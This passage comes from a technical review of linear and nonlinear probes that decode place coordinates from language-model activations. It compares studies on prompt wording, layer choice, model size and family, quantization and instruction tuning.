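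Random tokens may also interfere with the retrieval. For instance, the last of them might be processed as part of the name, or they might make the model less likely to process the name as a place. Putting the *same* ten random tokens before every name would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered, most of the harm would come from the variation between prompts. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report such a test.

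Capitalising every name doesn't add the same vector to every activation, because it changes how each name is split into tokens. "Lyon" might be a single token and "LYON" two, "LY" and "ON", while another name might split into four. The model then has to join these unfamiliar fragments in its early layers before it can retrieve anything about the place. Gurnee and Tegmark think capitals probably interfere with this step, so they were less surprised by the drop. Alternatively, the model may join the fragments correctly but have learned less about the capitalised form, which is rarer in ordinary text.

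### Averaging over several tokens

Reading only the last token might seem wasteful when a name has three or four. Barenholtz's results give a partial comparison. At layer 0, he fitted one probe to the vector of the last token and another to the average over all the tokens in the name:

| Llama-2-7B, World places | R² (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|
| Last token, layer 0 | 0.49 / 0.56 |
| Average over the name, layer 0 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
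| Last token, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

At layer 0, averaging over the name's tokens does slightly better than using the last token, whose vector cannot yet reflect the rest of the name. This gain is much smaller than the gain from processing the name through 24 layers. Pythia-2.8B shows the same pattern, with layer 0 scores of 0.50 / 0.57 for the last token and 0.52 / 0.60 for the average. Barenholtz did not average over the name at later layers, so it is unknown whether the earlier tokens hold useful information there that the last token lacks.

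Some researchers average over all the tokens in the prompt, as De Sabbata and colleagues did with an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. They wrote each name with its region after it, because names alone are often ambiguous; Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo. For "Verona, New Jersey", the average includes the tokens of "New Jersey", which can reflect the whole phrase.

The drawback of adding the region is that every place in New Jersey now has the same two words in its prompt, which alone will make their averages similar. De Sabbata and colleagues expected some similarity of this kind within each state or province. They were looking for spatial patterns and did not fit a coordinate probe. The problem would be worse for a probe, because it could learn where New Jersey is from the words "New Jersey". On Garg's proposed scale, adding the region raises both the floor and the score,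 so a researcher would have to calculate the floor from the full prompt, not just the name.

Chen and colleagues averaged activations over the prompt "The latitude and longitude of X is". GPT-Neo processes text from left to right, so its activations at the words before the name are identical for every city. Only the activations at the name and the final "is" differ. A longer name gives the identical part a smaller share of the average, so the average also reflects how many tokens the name has. Chen and colleagues also used DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions, so its activations at the opening words can also reflect the city.

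### Reading after the name

A later token can draw on the whole name and any words that follow it. Chu and colleagues took activations from five layers at the last position of a chat-style prompt, just before the model answers, and fitted small neural networks to them. Their inputs were descriptions of locations, which have no single name token, so the end of the prompt was a natural place to read.

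The activation at that position also has to support the prediction of the next token. If the model is about to write "45" for Lyon's latitude, it needs the latitude immediately but can retrieve the longitude later. If it is about to begin with "The coordinates are", it may need neither yet. Coordinates decoded there could therefore depend much more on the wording of the question than coordinates decoded at the place name. Nobody seems to have compared the two positions using the same places and the same model.

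The probe can also read a full stop added after the text. Gurnee and Tegmark added one to newspaper headlines, and a probe for the publication date did notably better on the full stop than on the headline's last word. They take this as a sign that the model stores a summary of the sentence at full stops.

They did not test a full stop with place names, where it may be less useful. The date of a headline can depend on several people and events spread over the sentence, and the last word may have little to do with any of them. A place name is a single unit, and factual information already tends to collect at its last token. On the other hand, a full stop shows that the name is complete, whereas "New York" without one could still continue with "City" or "Times".

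### How far the robustness extends

Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations "robust to prompting variations" in their abstract but "fairly robust" in the body of the paper. The second wording fits the results better, because adding random tokens to the prompt made the probes less accurate. The finding also comes from a narrow set of conditions, with base Llama-2 models, English prompts, names from mostly English sources, and random train-test splits.

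The effect of the prompt may differ between settings. Decoupes and Guille (2025), in *Étude des déterminants impactant la qualité de l'information géographique chez les LLMs*, found large gains over the bare name when a question preceded the names of French towns, and French questions mostly did better than English ones. They read the last layer, where the activation is closest to the prediction of the next word, which may partly explain why the question mattered more in their study.

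Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) fits probes for spatial variables in reasoning tasks, such as the relations between objects, and concludes that models construct spatial structure only when the task format and wording make it accessible. The best R² was 0.37 to 0.40. This is compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark, because the model has to work out such relations from the prompt, whereas it could have learned Lyon's location in training. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) reworded questions about times and places and scored the models' written answers. Performance fluctuated considerably for some models and tasks, but overall trends remained stable. Written answers can change with the wording even if the activation at the place name does not.

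No study seems to have compared the same names with and without a chat format, or in helpful and misleading contexts, such as "Paris" after a sentence about France and after one about Texas. Random tokens are distracting, but they don't point to a wrong location. If the decoded position of "Paris" moved towards Texas after the Texas sentence, this would show that the name token reflects which place the text refers to, beyond what the model associates with the name by default.

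No study seems to have varied the prompt under a regional holdout. Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries, states and boroughs but do not report those results by prompt, and Barenholtz withheld whole continents but used only bare names. This matters because a question could improve the score under a random split just by making the country easier to read from the activation, which might not help at all for a country the probe has never seen.

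## Choosing the layer

The name token has a separate activation at every layer, so the researcher has to choose which one to probe. Llama-2-7B has 33 layers to choose from, counting the input vectors as layer 0. The choice matters much more among the early layers than among the later ones. The probe's R² is about 0.35 lower at layer 0 than at a well-chosen layer, but it hardly changes between 60% and 75% of the way through the model.

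### How accuracy rises with depth

In the nine models that Gurnee and Tegmark probed, R² rose smoothly through about the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The patterns were fairly consistent for places and for dates. They show these curves only as charts. Their world map comes from layer 50 of 80 in Llama-2-70B.

Barenholtz provides numbers for three depths. He used layer 24 for most of his analyses and layer 19 for some others, and he reports random-split scores for both:

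| R² (latitude / longitude) | Layer 0 | Layer 19 of 32 | Layer 24 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.79 |

The layer 19 scores come from a slightly different random split, so differences of 0.01 are not meaningful. Each model's scores at these two layers differ by no more than that, as expected from Gurnee and Tegmark's description.

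The way the layers add to each other makes a plateau unsurprising. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so the activation at a late layer $L$ is the activation at a middle layer $m$ plus everything added since:

$$h_L = h_m + \sum_{\ell=m+1}^{L} \text{update}_\ell$$

At layer $L$, a probe with weights $w$ predicts $w \cdot h_m$ plus the contribution of the updates after layer $m$. If those updates vary little between places along $w$, a probe that worked at layer $m$ still works at layer $L$ once its intercept is adjusted. Information about location can therefore stay readable many layers after the model has stopped processing it. It can also become harder to read if later layers overwrite it or add other information along the same directions.

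A flat curve could also hide improvements, because R² mostly reflects the largest errors. Suppose the latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and the errors for half of the places shrink from 2 degrees to 1 between two layers. The average squared error falls by 1.5, which raises R² by only $1.5/625 \approx 0.002$. Median errors by layer would better show whether the later layers add precision.

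### How much the input vectors already contain

Gurnee and Tegmark's curves begin at layer 1 and leave out layer 0, where the activation depends only on the last token. At layer 0, the probe must predict the same location for every name ending in "County", yet it still reaches an R² of about 0.5. That is more than half of Llama-2-7B's final score, before the model has done any processing. Endings such as "County", "shire" and "ville" are much more common in some countries than in others, and even a meaningless fragment can suggest a language.

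The rise in score from layer 0 to layer 24 seems to come from more than joining the pieces of each name. If the layers did only that, a probe given all the pieces at the start should do nearly as well as one at layer 24. In Barenholtz's results, given earlier, averaging the input vectors over each name closed only 8 to 14% of the gap between the layer 0 and layer 24 scores.

The same test gives a different result for people. Llama-2-7B's R² for the year in which a historical figure died is 0.31 with the last token's input vector, 0.52 with the average over the name and 0.78 at the selected layer. Averaging accounts for 45% of the total rise, and for half of it in Pythia-2.8B. Perhaps the last token of a surname is less informative about a person's century than the last token of a place name is about its region, so the other tokens have more to add.

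Barenholtz concludes that joining tokens explains part of the rise but that most of it comes from processing the name in context. Most of the added accuracy comes from putting places in the right country. The conclusion seems right, but averaging is a crude way to join tokens because it ignores their order and cannot turn "Bas" and "ilica" into a word with its own meaning.

His static word vectors help to fill this gap because they cover whole words. When averaged over the name, they score about as well as the averaged fragments, so joining fragments into words doesn't seem to add much by itself.

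Identifying the particular place that the words name may add a lot more. For places that have a Wikipedia vector, averaging the vectors for the words in the name gives 0.61 / 0.66. A single vector for the whole place, learned by the same method from the same text, gives 0.79 / 0.79, and Llama-2-7B reaches 0.89 / 0.90. Much of the rise across layers could therefore come from working out which place the full name refers to and retrieving what the model has learned about it. This is only an analogy, because the Wikipedia vectors are not stages in Llama-2's processing. But it suggests that "joining the name" covers two very different steps, combining the words and identifying the place, and that Barenholtz's average only tests the first, easier one.

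### Where the best layer is

Other studies appear to differ on where accuracy peaks. Godey and colleagues found that the best layer was "generally the last one". Like Gurnee and Tegmark, they used the World list of names, read the last token of each name and fitted ridge regressions, so differences in the list, token or type of probe cannot explain the result. Both studies also included Llama-2 and Pythia models.

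The two findings can both be true if the plateau is nearly flat. If a probe scored 0.870 halfway through a model and 0.872 at the end, Gurnee and Tegmark would describe this as a plateau, while Godey and colleagues would name the last layer as the best. Godey and colleagues give no scores for the other layers, so the margin could be this small.

Many of their models were also much smaller than Llama-2-7B and had fewer layers. Half of a 12-layer model is six layers, which may not be enough to join the tokens and retrieve the facts, so accuracy might still be rising at the last layer. However, Gurnee and Tegmark's models included Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, and they don't describe it as an exception to the general pattern.

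Barenholtz's results conflict more directly with a preference for the last layer. His selection procedure could have chosen layer 28 or 32, but for places it chose layer 24 in both models. Godey and colleagues put "Where is" before the name, while Barenholtz used the name alone, and this difference might matter more in layers close to the output. Software could also contribute to the conflict. For many models, Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library applies a final normalisation to the last layer's activations but not to the others, which could make the last layer easier or harder to probe. Godey and colleagues don't say whether their activations were normalised this way.

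The results from Chen and colleagues fit the plateau well. In DeBERTa-v2, the probe's error was lower in later layers than in earlier ones and stabilised around layer 12 of the 24 they probed. Their maps of the predicted cities were better at layer 12 and the last layer than at layers 0 and 6. For GPT-Neo, the maps from layer 12 and the last layer looked much alike. Both models therefore level off about halfway through the layers probed, even though Chen and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt.

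Chu and colleagues report a clearer exception. They probed five layers of GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models that they had fine-tuned on descriptions of places in Los Angeles and London. In most settings, the error fell substantially towards the later layers and was lowest near the final one. This is hard to dismiss as a tiny difference on a plateau, but almost everything about the experiment differs from the others:

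- **Task.** The inputs were descriptions taken from Airbnb listings, such as "Five-minute walk from the beach", and the probe predicted the listing's coordinates. Many addresses could fit the same description.
- **Token.** The prompt asked for the latitude and longitude of the described place. Chu and colleagues then supplied the start of the answer, which repeated the description and added "is at", and read the activation at the point where the coordinates would follow.
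- **Probe.** They fitted a small neural network at each layer, where the other studies compared layers mainly with linear regressions.
- **Training.** The probe's training and test examples both came from the data used for fine-tuning, so the tuned models had already seen each description paired with its location. One listing could also supply several descriptions, and a random split could put some of them in the probe's training set and others in its test set.

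The token is probably the most important of these differences. After "is at", the model has to predict the coordinates, and it settles on the next token in its last layers, so information about the location should be clearest there. The type of probe is a less likely cause. A neural network probe can recover information stored nonlinearly, so if anything it should do better than a linear probe at layers where the location is present but not yet stored linearly.

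Fine-tuning could also contribute to the late peak. The tuned models had lower errors than the untuned ones, and training a model to connect locations with descriptions may change its later layers most. Decoding coordinates from the tuned models at the end of the description, before "is at", would distinguish the effect of fine-tuning from that of the token's position. If accuracy then levelled off halfway through the layers, the late peak would come from the token's position.

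For place names read at the name token, the evidence supports a plateau in decoding accuracy from about the middle of the model, and the small differences between later layers may be meaningless. It would be a mistake to assume the same depth works at a token where the model is about to answer.

### Selecting a layer without the test places

The simplest way to choose a layer, scoring all of them on the test places and reporting the best, inflates the result because the best layer's lead is partly due to chance. Suppose eight layers on the plateau all have a true R² of 0.870, and chance adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each test score. The highest of the eight scores will average about 0.877. In practice, the inflation is probably smaller, because all the layers are scored on the same test places and their errors therefore tend to be positively correlated.

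An error of this size is negligible compared with the gap between Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. It matters more for claims about which layer is best, because when several layers score about the same, chance alone can decide which scores highest. Godey and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of places to choose the layer.

Barenholtz avoided the problem by using only the training data to choose the layer. He then refitted the probe at that layer on all the training places and scored it once on the test places. In Llama-2-7B, layer 24 was best for both places and historical figures. In Pythia-2.8B, layer 28 was best for historical figures but not for places, so the best layer can depend on the kind of information being decoded.

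The same procedure would leak information when the test withholds a whole continent, because Gurnee and Tegmark's training set includes places from every continent. If Africa is the test continent, for example, African places would influence the probe through the choice of layer, even though the final fit excludes them. For these tests, Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance at 19, the 60% depth that Gurnee and Tegmark had used.

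This is a sensible precaution, but the choice of 60% depth is not fully independent of the data. Gurnee and Tegmark had fitted probes at every layer using the same World places, and they don't explain how they chose that depth. The effect is probably negligible because the random-split curve is flat there.

The best layer for a random split may not be the best for an unfamiliar region. A layer could distinguish countries very clearly and still give poor predictions of where an unseen country lies. To choose a layer for the test on Africa, a researcher could set aside all African places, withhold each of the other continents in turn from training, and keep the layer that best predicts locations on the withheld continents. This takes more computing, but it selects the layer for the ability that the final test measures.

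### Geographical patterns without a coordinate probe

The best layer also depends on what the researcher means by geographical information. De Sabbata and colleagues measured spatial autocorrelation in an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B at layers 7, 15 and 31, counting from zero, which are the eighth, sixteenth and last of the model's 32 layers. They also took the activations partway through each layer, after attention but before the feed-forward network, so their "layer 15" is not the same point as layer 15 in Barenholtz's numbering.

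They treated each of the activation's 4,096 entries as a map, with one value for every place name, and calculated its Moran's I, which compares each place's value with those of its neighbours. Moran's I is close to 0 if values are scattered at random and approaches 1 if neighbours have nearly the same value. Of the 12,288 entries at the three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a statistically significant Moran's I of at least 0.3.

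De Sabbata and colleagues describe a few examples but don't break this total down by layer, so it cannot show whether geographical patterns become more common with depth. At layer 7, the entry with the second-highest autocorrelation was high throughout New York State and Northern Ireland and increased gradually from northern to southern Italy. At layer 15, one entry looked very similar, and another was high in East Anglia and the East Midlands but lower in big cities such as London and Manchester. The top entry at layer 31 was high in New York State, low in Pennsylvania and patchy across Italy, which they interpret as a return to local or very broad regions.

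Some of these patterns, such as the high values throughout New York State, may reflect only the region names in the prompts. The gradient in Italy is more interesting because no prompt mentioned the north or the south. But the prompts named the province, and the input vectors for the province names may already differ between north and south. Measuring Moran's I at layer 0 would show how much of the gradient the first seven layers added.

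De Sabbata and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 15. Only 67 features (0.2%) passed the same test for spatial patterns, which they take as a sign that geographical information is sparse and diffuse. That percentage is misleading, because 99.53% of the features were zero for every place name. The 67 make up more than 40% of the roughly 154 features that were ever active. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they trained the autoencoder only on this layer, so the features cannot be compared across depths.

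Chen and colleagues also compared the distances between countries' activations with the real distances between the countries, a method that doesn't require fitting coordinates. They used layer 16 of DeBERTa-v2 and layer 24 of GPT-Neo. The average rank correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean that the two sets of distances were in the same order. This is consistent with the much clearer maps from their probes, because the distance between two activations reflects every difference between the countries, while a probe can pick out the few directions that relate to location.

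### Readable and usable layers

A probe can decode coordinates well from a layer even when the model cannot use that layer's activation for a particular prediction. In a left-to-right model, each layer's attention uses the activations that the layer below produced for earlier tokens. The last layer has no layer above it, so its activation at "Paris" can only affect the prediction of the next token.

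In the prompt "Paris is located in the country of", the model predicts the country several tokens after "Paris". Replacing the last layer's activation at "Paris" with the one for Tokyo would not change that prediction, even if a probe could locate both cities perfectly from those activations. Later tokens can only get information from the "Paris" position through earlier layers. A probe at the last layer is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses information about the place, even if it has the highest R².

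Chen and colleagues edited GPT-Neo's activations at layer 12 of 24, which leaves twelve layers in which the edit can affect later tokens. The model's scores for the correct country show the same imbalance as the accuracies reported earlier. They rose by an average of 0.0118 when the edits moved the decoded position closer to the truth and fell by 9.25 when the edits moved it away. If the other words' scores had stayed the same, the fall would have divided the odds of the correct country by about 10,000.

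In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used their country classifier to compare these edits with random changes to the activation. Moving the activation away from the true location reduced the classifier's accuracy, while random changes did not affect it. This makes it less likely that any disturbance of the activation would have had the same effect. But the test covered only the classifier, so the edits may still have affected the model's own answers by pushing the activation into an unnatural state.

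The edits are decent evidence that the layers after 12 use something that the probe's direction captures. Chen and colleagues edited only one layer, so the edits don't show which later layers use it or whether editing layer 6 or layer 18 would have worked better. Repeating the edit at every layer would show where its effect on the answer fades. The effect must fade by the last layer, even if the probe's accuracy stays high through that layer.

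Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments with single neurons point to a similar part of the model. The two space neurons they set to zero in Llama-2-7B are both in layer 20 of 32, just beyond the 60% depth at which they report their main results. The two time neurons they examined are in layers 18 and 19. The damage from zeroing the space neurons suggests that the model makes some use of them, but they don't report how many similar neurons the other layers contain.

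## Choosing the model: size, family and training data

Coordinate probes are generally more accurate on larger language models, but model family can matter more than size. In Barenholtz's re-analysis, replacing Pythia-2.8B with Llama-2-7B raised R² on the World places from 0.74 to 0.87, which halved the unexplained variance. In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, replacing Llama-2-7B with a model ten times its size cut the unexplained variance by only a quarter. The two families also differ in training data, so it is hard to tell what caused the larger gain.

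### Size within Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark report these scores for the three Llama-2 models, all read 60% of the way through the layers:

| R² | World | USA | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Every list improves at every step, but which list improves most depends on the measure:

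| Change from 7B to 70B | World | USA | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in R² | 0.030 | 0.065 | 0.140 |
| Fall in unexplained variance | 25% | 32% | 18% |
| Fall in typical error | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Fall in proximity error | 0% | 16% | 21% |

For the World list, the unexplained variance fell by 25%, from 0.119 to 0.089, which lowers the typical error by 14%. R² rose most for New York, partly because it started with the most room to improve. The error fell by the smallest percentage for New York and the largest for the USA list.

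New York is ahead again on proximity error, while the World list shows no gain, with an error of 0.071 for both the 7B and the 70B model. Perhaps the larger model mainly corrects a few very large errors, which count heavily in R². Alternatively, if the predictions for Lyon and all its neighbours become more accurate, more of the neighbours' predictions will land near Lyon, and Lyon's proximity error may not change.

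Gurnee and Tegmark note that the largest model has the best relative performance on New York, and suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities. This is a lot to infer from three models, especially when the trend depends mostly on the 70B model. Nearly 90% of the rise in R² on New York comes between 13B and 70B.

Garg gives a stronger reason for doubt. Repeating the New York test with Llama-2-7B gave an R² of 0.218, almost exactly the published figure, but a predictor that used only the spelling of the names reached 0.33. Names that mention a borough or a well-known street would help such a predictor. The 70B model's 0.359 is within the confidence interval of this spelling baseline, and the 7B model's score is below it. The 70B model's score covers only about 4% of the range between the baseline and a perfect R² of 1.

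A score below the floor doesn't prove that the activations contain nothing beyond the spelling, because the probe may miss some of the spelling information while picking up other information about location. Fitting one probe to the spelling and the activations together would show whether the activations add anything. Until someone does this for all three sizes, the New York scores are weak evidence that larger models have learned the layout of the city.

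### Accuracy across families

Godey and colleagues ran the World names through eleven families of models, many of them much smaller than Llama-2. Six process text from left to right: GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, mGPT and Llama-2. The other five are two-way encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and XLM-R. Accuracy rose with size in families of both kinds, and even very small models produced a recognisable world map.

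Encoders did about as well as left-to-right models of the same size, and BERT did better than the other encoders. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched Pythia-1B, which is three times as large. Google trained BERT on books and English Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place list, so this overlap may have helped. But the smaller ELECTRA models were trained on the same text and did worse, so the overlap can't be the whole explanation.

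Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that Liétard and colleagues found only limited geographical information because their models were too small. But one of those models was BERT-Large, which Godey and colleagues found to be as good as a model three times its size. Liétard and colleagues also fitted their probes to only about 2,800 cities, whereas the World list has more than 31,000 training places, so the short list may have contributed to their result as much as model size did.

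The multilingual models did somewhat worse, with XLM-R scoring below the other encoders and mGPT slightly behind Pythia models of the same size. This surprised Godey and colleagues, who had expected text in many languages to cover the world more evenly. One possible reason is that a multilingual model divides its parameters among many languages, while the test uses mostly English names in an English question. Probing the same models with each place's local name would help test this.

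Errors also became more unequal across countries as models grew. Godey and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Inequality can rise even when errors fall for every country. If one country's squared error falls from 100 to 50 and another's from 200 to 150, both fall by 50, but the second goes from twice the first to three times the first. In the Pythia models, errors fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly.

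### Size or training data

Gurnee and Tegmark call the gap between Llama-2 and Pythia "especially striking" and suspect it comes from the amount of training text. Meta trained Llama-2 on about 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times the 300 billion that the research group EleutherAI used for Pythia. If the two collections had a similar mix of text, a village mentioned ten times in Pythia's data would be mentioned nearly seventy times in Llama-2's. The extra mentions would plausibly help a model learn where the village is.

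The model families differ in the mix of their training data, and also in architecture and tokenizer. Barenholtz acknowledges that his comparisons cannot separate the effects of data, architecture, training objective and the number of inputs to the probe. His two language models also differ in size. Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which are closer in size, but even a large gap between those two could come from differences other than training data.

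Results from static word vectors suggest that the kind of training text can matter as well as the amount. Barenholtz used Word2Vec vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of news and GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire. Word2Vec was better for places, with an R² of 0.54 for latitude and 0.57 for longitude, against 0.47 and 0.53 for GloVe. GloVe was better for the year in which a historical figure died, with an R² of 0.50 against 0.42, despite being trained on far less text. The two methods also learn their vectors differently, so the training text may not explain these differences.

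The evidence that model size matters is better than the evidence that training data matters, because researchers can compare sizes within a family. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so the rise in accuracy from the smallest to the largest cannot come from extra data.

Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, would allow the opposite comparison, keeping size fixed while the amount of data grows. If Pythia-2.8B's curve were still rising steeply at 300 billion tokens, Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation would be more convincing. If it had flattened by 100 billion, the kind of text or the architecture would be a better explanation. A checkpoint differs slightly from a model trained on less text, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but the shape of the curve would still be informative.

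Gurnee and Tegmark proposed using training checkpoints to find out whether a model organises separate "is in this place" features into a coherent map at some point in training, or only gradually. No published study seems to have tried this with place names, although the checkpoints already exist. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used them for Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters and for two OLMo-2 models, which the research institute Ai2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The study measured how the activations spread over their available directions and found three phases in training, but it did not decode coordinates.

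*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) gives indirect evidence that training data, rather than size, can limit the accuracy of even a small model's map. It trained Llama-3.2-1B and other models on descriptions of how nearby points of interest relate to each other, then decoded the points' coordinates with a small neural network. For Llama-3.2-1B, R² was at least 0.96 on both axes. A model with 1 billion parameters can hold a very accurate map of a limited area if its training text describes the area in detail. This does not show that a model of that size could map the whole world as accurately while also learning everything else a general-purpose model learns.

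### More inputs for the probe

A larger model usually has longer activation vectors. Llama-2-70B's are twice as long as Llama-2-7B's, so its probe has twice as many inputs. Some of the gain from size could come from these extra inputs rather than from more precise information about location.

Godey and colleagues tested this possibility by joining each activation vector to a copy of itself, which doubled the number of inputs without adding information. Scores fell slightly for every model, so they concluded that the number of inputs alone does not explain the advantage of larger models.

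The test is much less informative than it looks, because duplicating the inputs barely changes a ridge regression. Suppose the probe gives the weights $w_1$ to the original activation $a$ and $w_2$ to the copy. Its prediction, leaving out the intercept, is

$$w_1 \cdot a + w_2 \cdot a = (w_1 + w_2) \cdot a$$

Only the sum $w = w_1 + w_2$ affects the prediction. For a given sum, the penalty $\lambda(\|w_1\|^2 + \|w_2\|^2)$ is smallest when both halves equal $w/2$, which gives

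$$\lambda\left(\left\|\tfrac{w}{2}\right\|^2 + \left\|\tfrac{w}{2}\right\|^2\right) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The duplicated probe is therefore the original probe with half the penalty. If the researcher tunes $\lambda$ over a wide enough range, the two probes give the same predictions. With a fixed $\lambda$, the score may rise or fall slightly, which could account for the small drop. The main concern is that a wider model gives the probe more distinct inputs, which duplicating existing inputs cannot reproduce.

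Barenholtz's method is better suited to the question. He reduced each model's activations to their 300 largest principal components before fitting the probe, so that every model supplied the same number of inputs:

| R² (latitude / longitude) | All inputs | 300 components |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| Difference | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.09 |

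Both models lose only 0.01 to 0.02, and the gap between them stays the same. Llama-2-7B's advantage over Pythia-2.8B therefore does not depend on its longer vectors. Barenholtz did not test Llama-2-70B, so this result doesn't show how much the extra inputs contribute to the gain from 7B to 70B. Gurnee and Tegmark fit probes to different numbers of principal components for all three Llama-2 models, but published the scores only as curves.

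### Quantization and instruction tuning

The same model often exists in several versions. A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests. Either can be quantized, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 GB for its weights alone, more than the 80 GB on a single Nvidia A100 graphics card. At 4 bits it needs about 35 GB, but each stored number can take only 16 values.

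Decoupes and Guille made the widest comparison of such versions in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, the 2026 English version of their French paper. They tested 29 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the 1,000 most populous towns in France. For each model, they fitted a ridge probe to the last layer's activations for 100 towns and measured its errors in kilometres on the other 900. They also asked the models for the towns' coordinates and scored the written answers.

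With 16-bit weights, probe accuracy tended to increase with model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Quantizing to 4 bits reduced accuracy in every case. The 70B Llama and 72B Qwen models, which fitted on the graphics card only at 4 bits, did no better than 7B or 14B models at 16 bits, and sometimes did worse. Decoupes and Guille therefore recommend the largest model that fits in memory without quantization.

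A size comparison in a probing study can therefore go wrong if only the largest models are quantized. Growth beyond 14B may still help, since Decoupes and Guille had no 70B model at full precision to compare. Their small training set may also exaggerate the harm from quantization. A 70B Llama model supplies 8,192 inputs per town, more than 80 times the number of training towns, so even modest noise from quantization could distort the fit. Repeating the comparison with several thousand towns would show how much geographical information the 4-bit models lose.

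Base Llama models gave better probes than their instruction-tuned versions, while Mistral and Qwen showed little difference. The tuned model did do worse in the first version of Mistral-7B, but later versions gradually closed this gap. Decoupes and Guille suggest that tuning the Llama models may have removed some geographical information or left it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. They propose using nonlinear probes to find out which. Reading a middle layer would also help, because tuning may change the last layer most without affecting what the model retrieves earlier.

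French questions that ask for the coordinates generally worked better, but Llama-3.1-8B was also an exception to this pattern. Comparing model families with a single prompt could therefore favour whichever family responds best to that wording.

### Decoded and written coordinates

The pattern was somewhat different for the written answers, where the best model was the base version of Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters and a mean error of 87 km. Below 7B, only the instruction-tuned versions gave enough usable answers to score, because the base versions often failed to follow the request. At larger sizes, base versions mostly did better than instruction-tuned ones, as in the probe results for Llama. The 4-bit 70B Llama models produced too many unusable answers to be included.

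Some errors in the answers have little to do with whether the model knows where a town is. Several Mistral and Llama models failed to write negative longitudes, so towns in western France appeared on the wrong side of the Greenwich meridian. Brest, at 4.5° W, would appear about 660 km too far east, even if the model had the right number of degrees. A probe could still place the town correctly, because the regression supplies the sign.

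Other errors may come from how the researchers read the models' answers. Decoupes and Guille (2025) reported that some tuned Mistral models gave neighbouring towns the same coordinates, as if the models had divided France into a grid. The 2026 version of the paper omits this finding and warns that unusual characters in the output truncated some coordinates to whole degrees, which would also produce a grid.

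Probes and written answers can rank model families differently. Decoupes and Guille found that probes on Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 were nearly as accurate as probes on comparable models, but that the Llama models' written answers were much worse. They suggest that these models hold geographical information that they fail to express. The comparison between methods is not direct, because the probe has the advantage of learning from 100 towns with known coordinates. But the results do show that a poor written answer is weak evidence that the location is missing from the activations.

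### Newer models

Much of the recent work still uses Llama-2-7B. Modell and Barenholtz both used it in 2026, and so did Garg for the New York test. This makes their results easy to compare with those of the original study, but the model dates from 2023.

The broadest test of newer models is in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which fitted ridge probes to 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and 3.2, Gemma-2, Phi and Mistral models. The probes recovered a world map from every model. On Qwen3-1.7B, for example, they reached an R² of 0.62 for one coordinate and 0.66 for the other.

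This is good evidence that the basic result is not peculiar to Llama-2. It is weaker evidence of how accuracy depends on size or family. Wu and colleagues used cities named in prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for the World list. The Qwen models were base versions, while the Llama and Gemma models were instruction-tuned, and the models of 24B parameters or more were quantized to 4 or 8 bits. Wu and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization made little difference to other tests on a 32B model, but this does not rule out the losses that Decoupes and Guille found at 4 bits.

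Wu and colleagues also warn against treating the sizes in a family as one model scaled up. The Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, which may differ in data and training method. In their main experiment, they steered models towards concepts, and the effect seemed to rise with model size. The rise disappeared once they chose the layer on separate data or adjusted the intervention to each model's typical activation length. That experiment did not involve coordinates, but comparing coordinates across model sizes could go wrong in a similar way, for instance if one fixed layer suits some models better than others.

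Most of the evidence on still newer models comes from versions fine-tuned on street-level descriptions of Los Angeles and London. Chu and colleagues trained 262 million additional weights for Gemma-4-12B but only about 120 million each for Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, so differences between the families could partly reflect the number of weights trained. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS described locations less accurately than a baseline that picked descriptions at random from the training data. Those descriptions were real Airbnb text and matched the style of the reference answers, so the result may understate what the models know about the two cities.

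No study seems to have used the World list to probe OLMo-2, open models larger than 72B, or the original versions of these three models. OLMo-2 would be especially useful because its checkpoints are public. A reproduction with Llama-3 exists, but it mainly concerns the shape of the globe, which the next section discusses.

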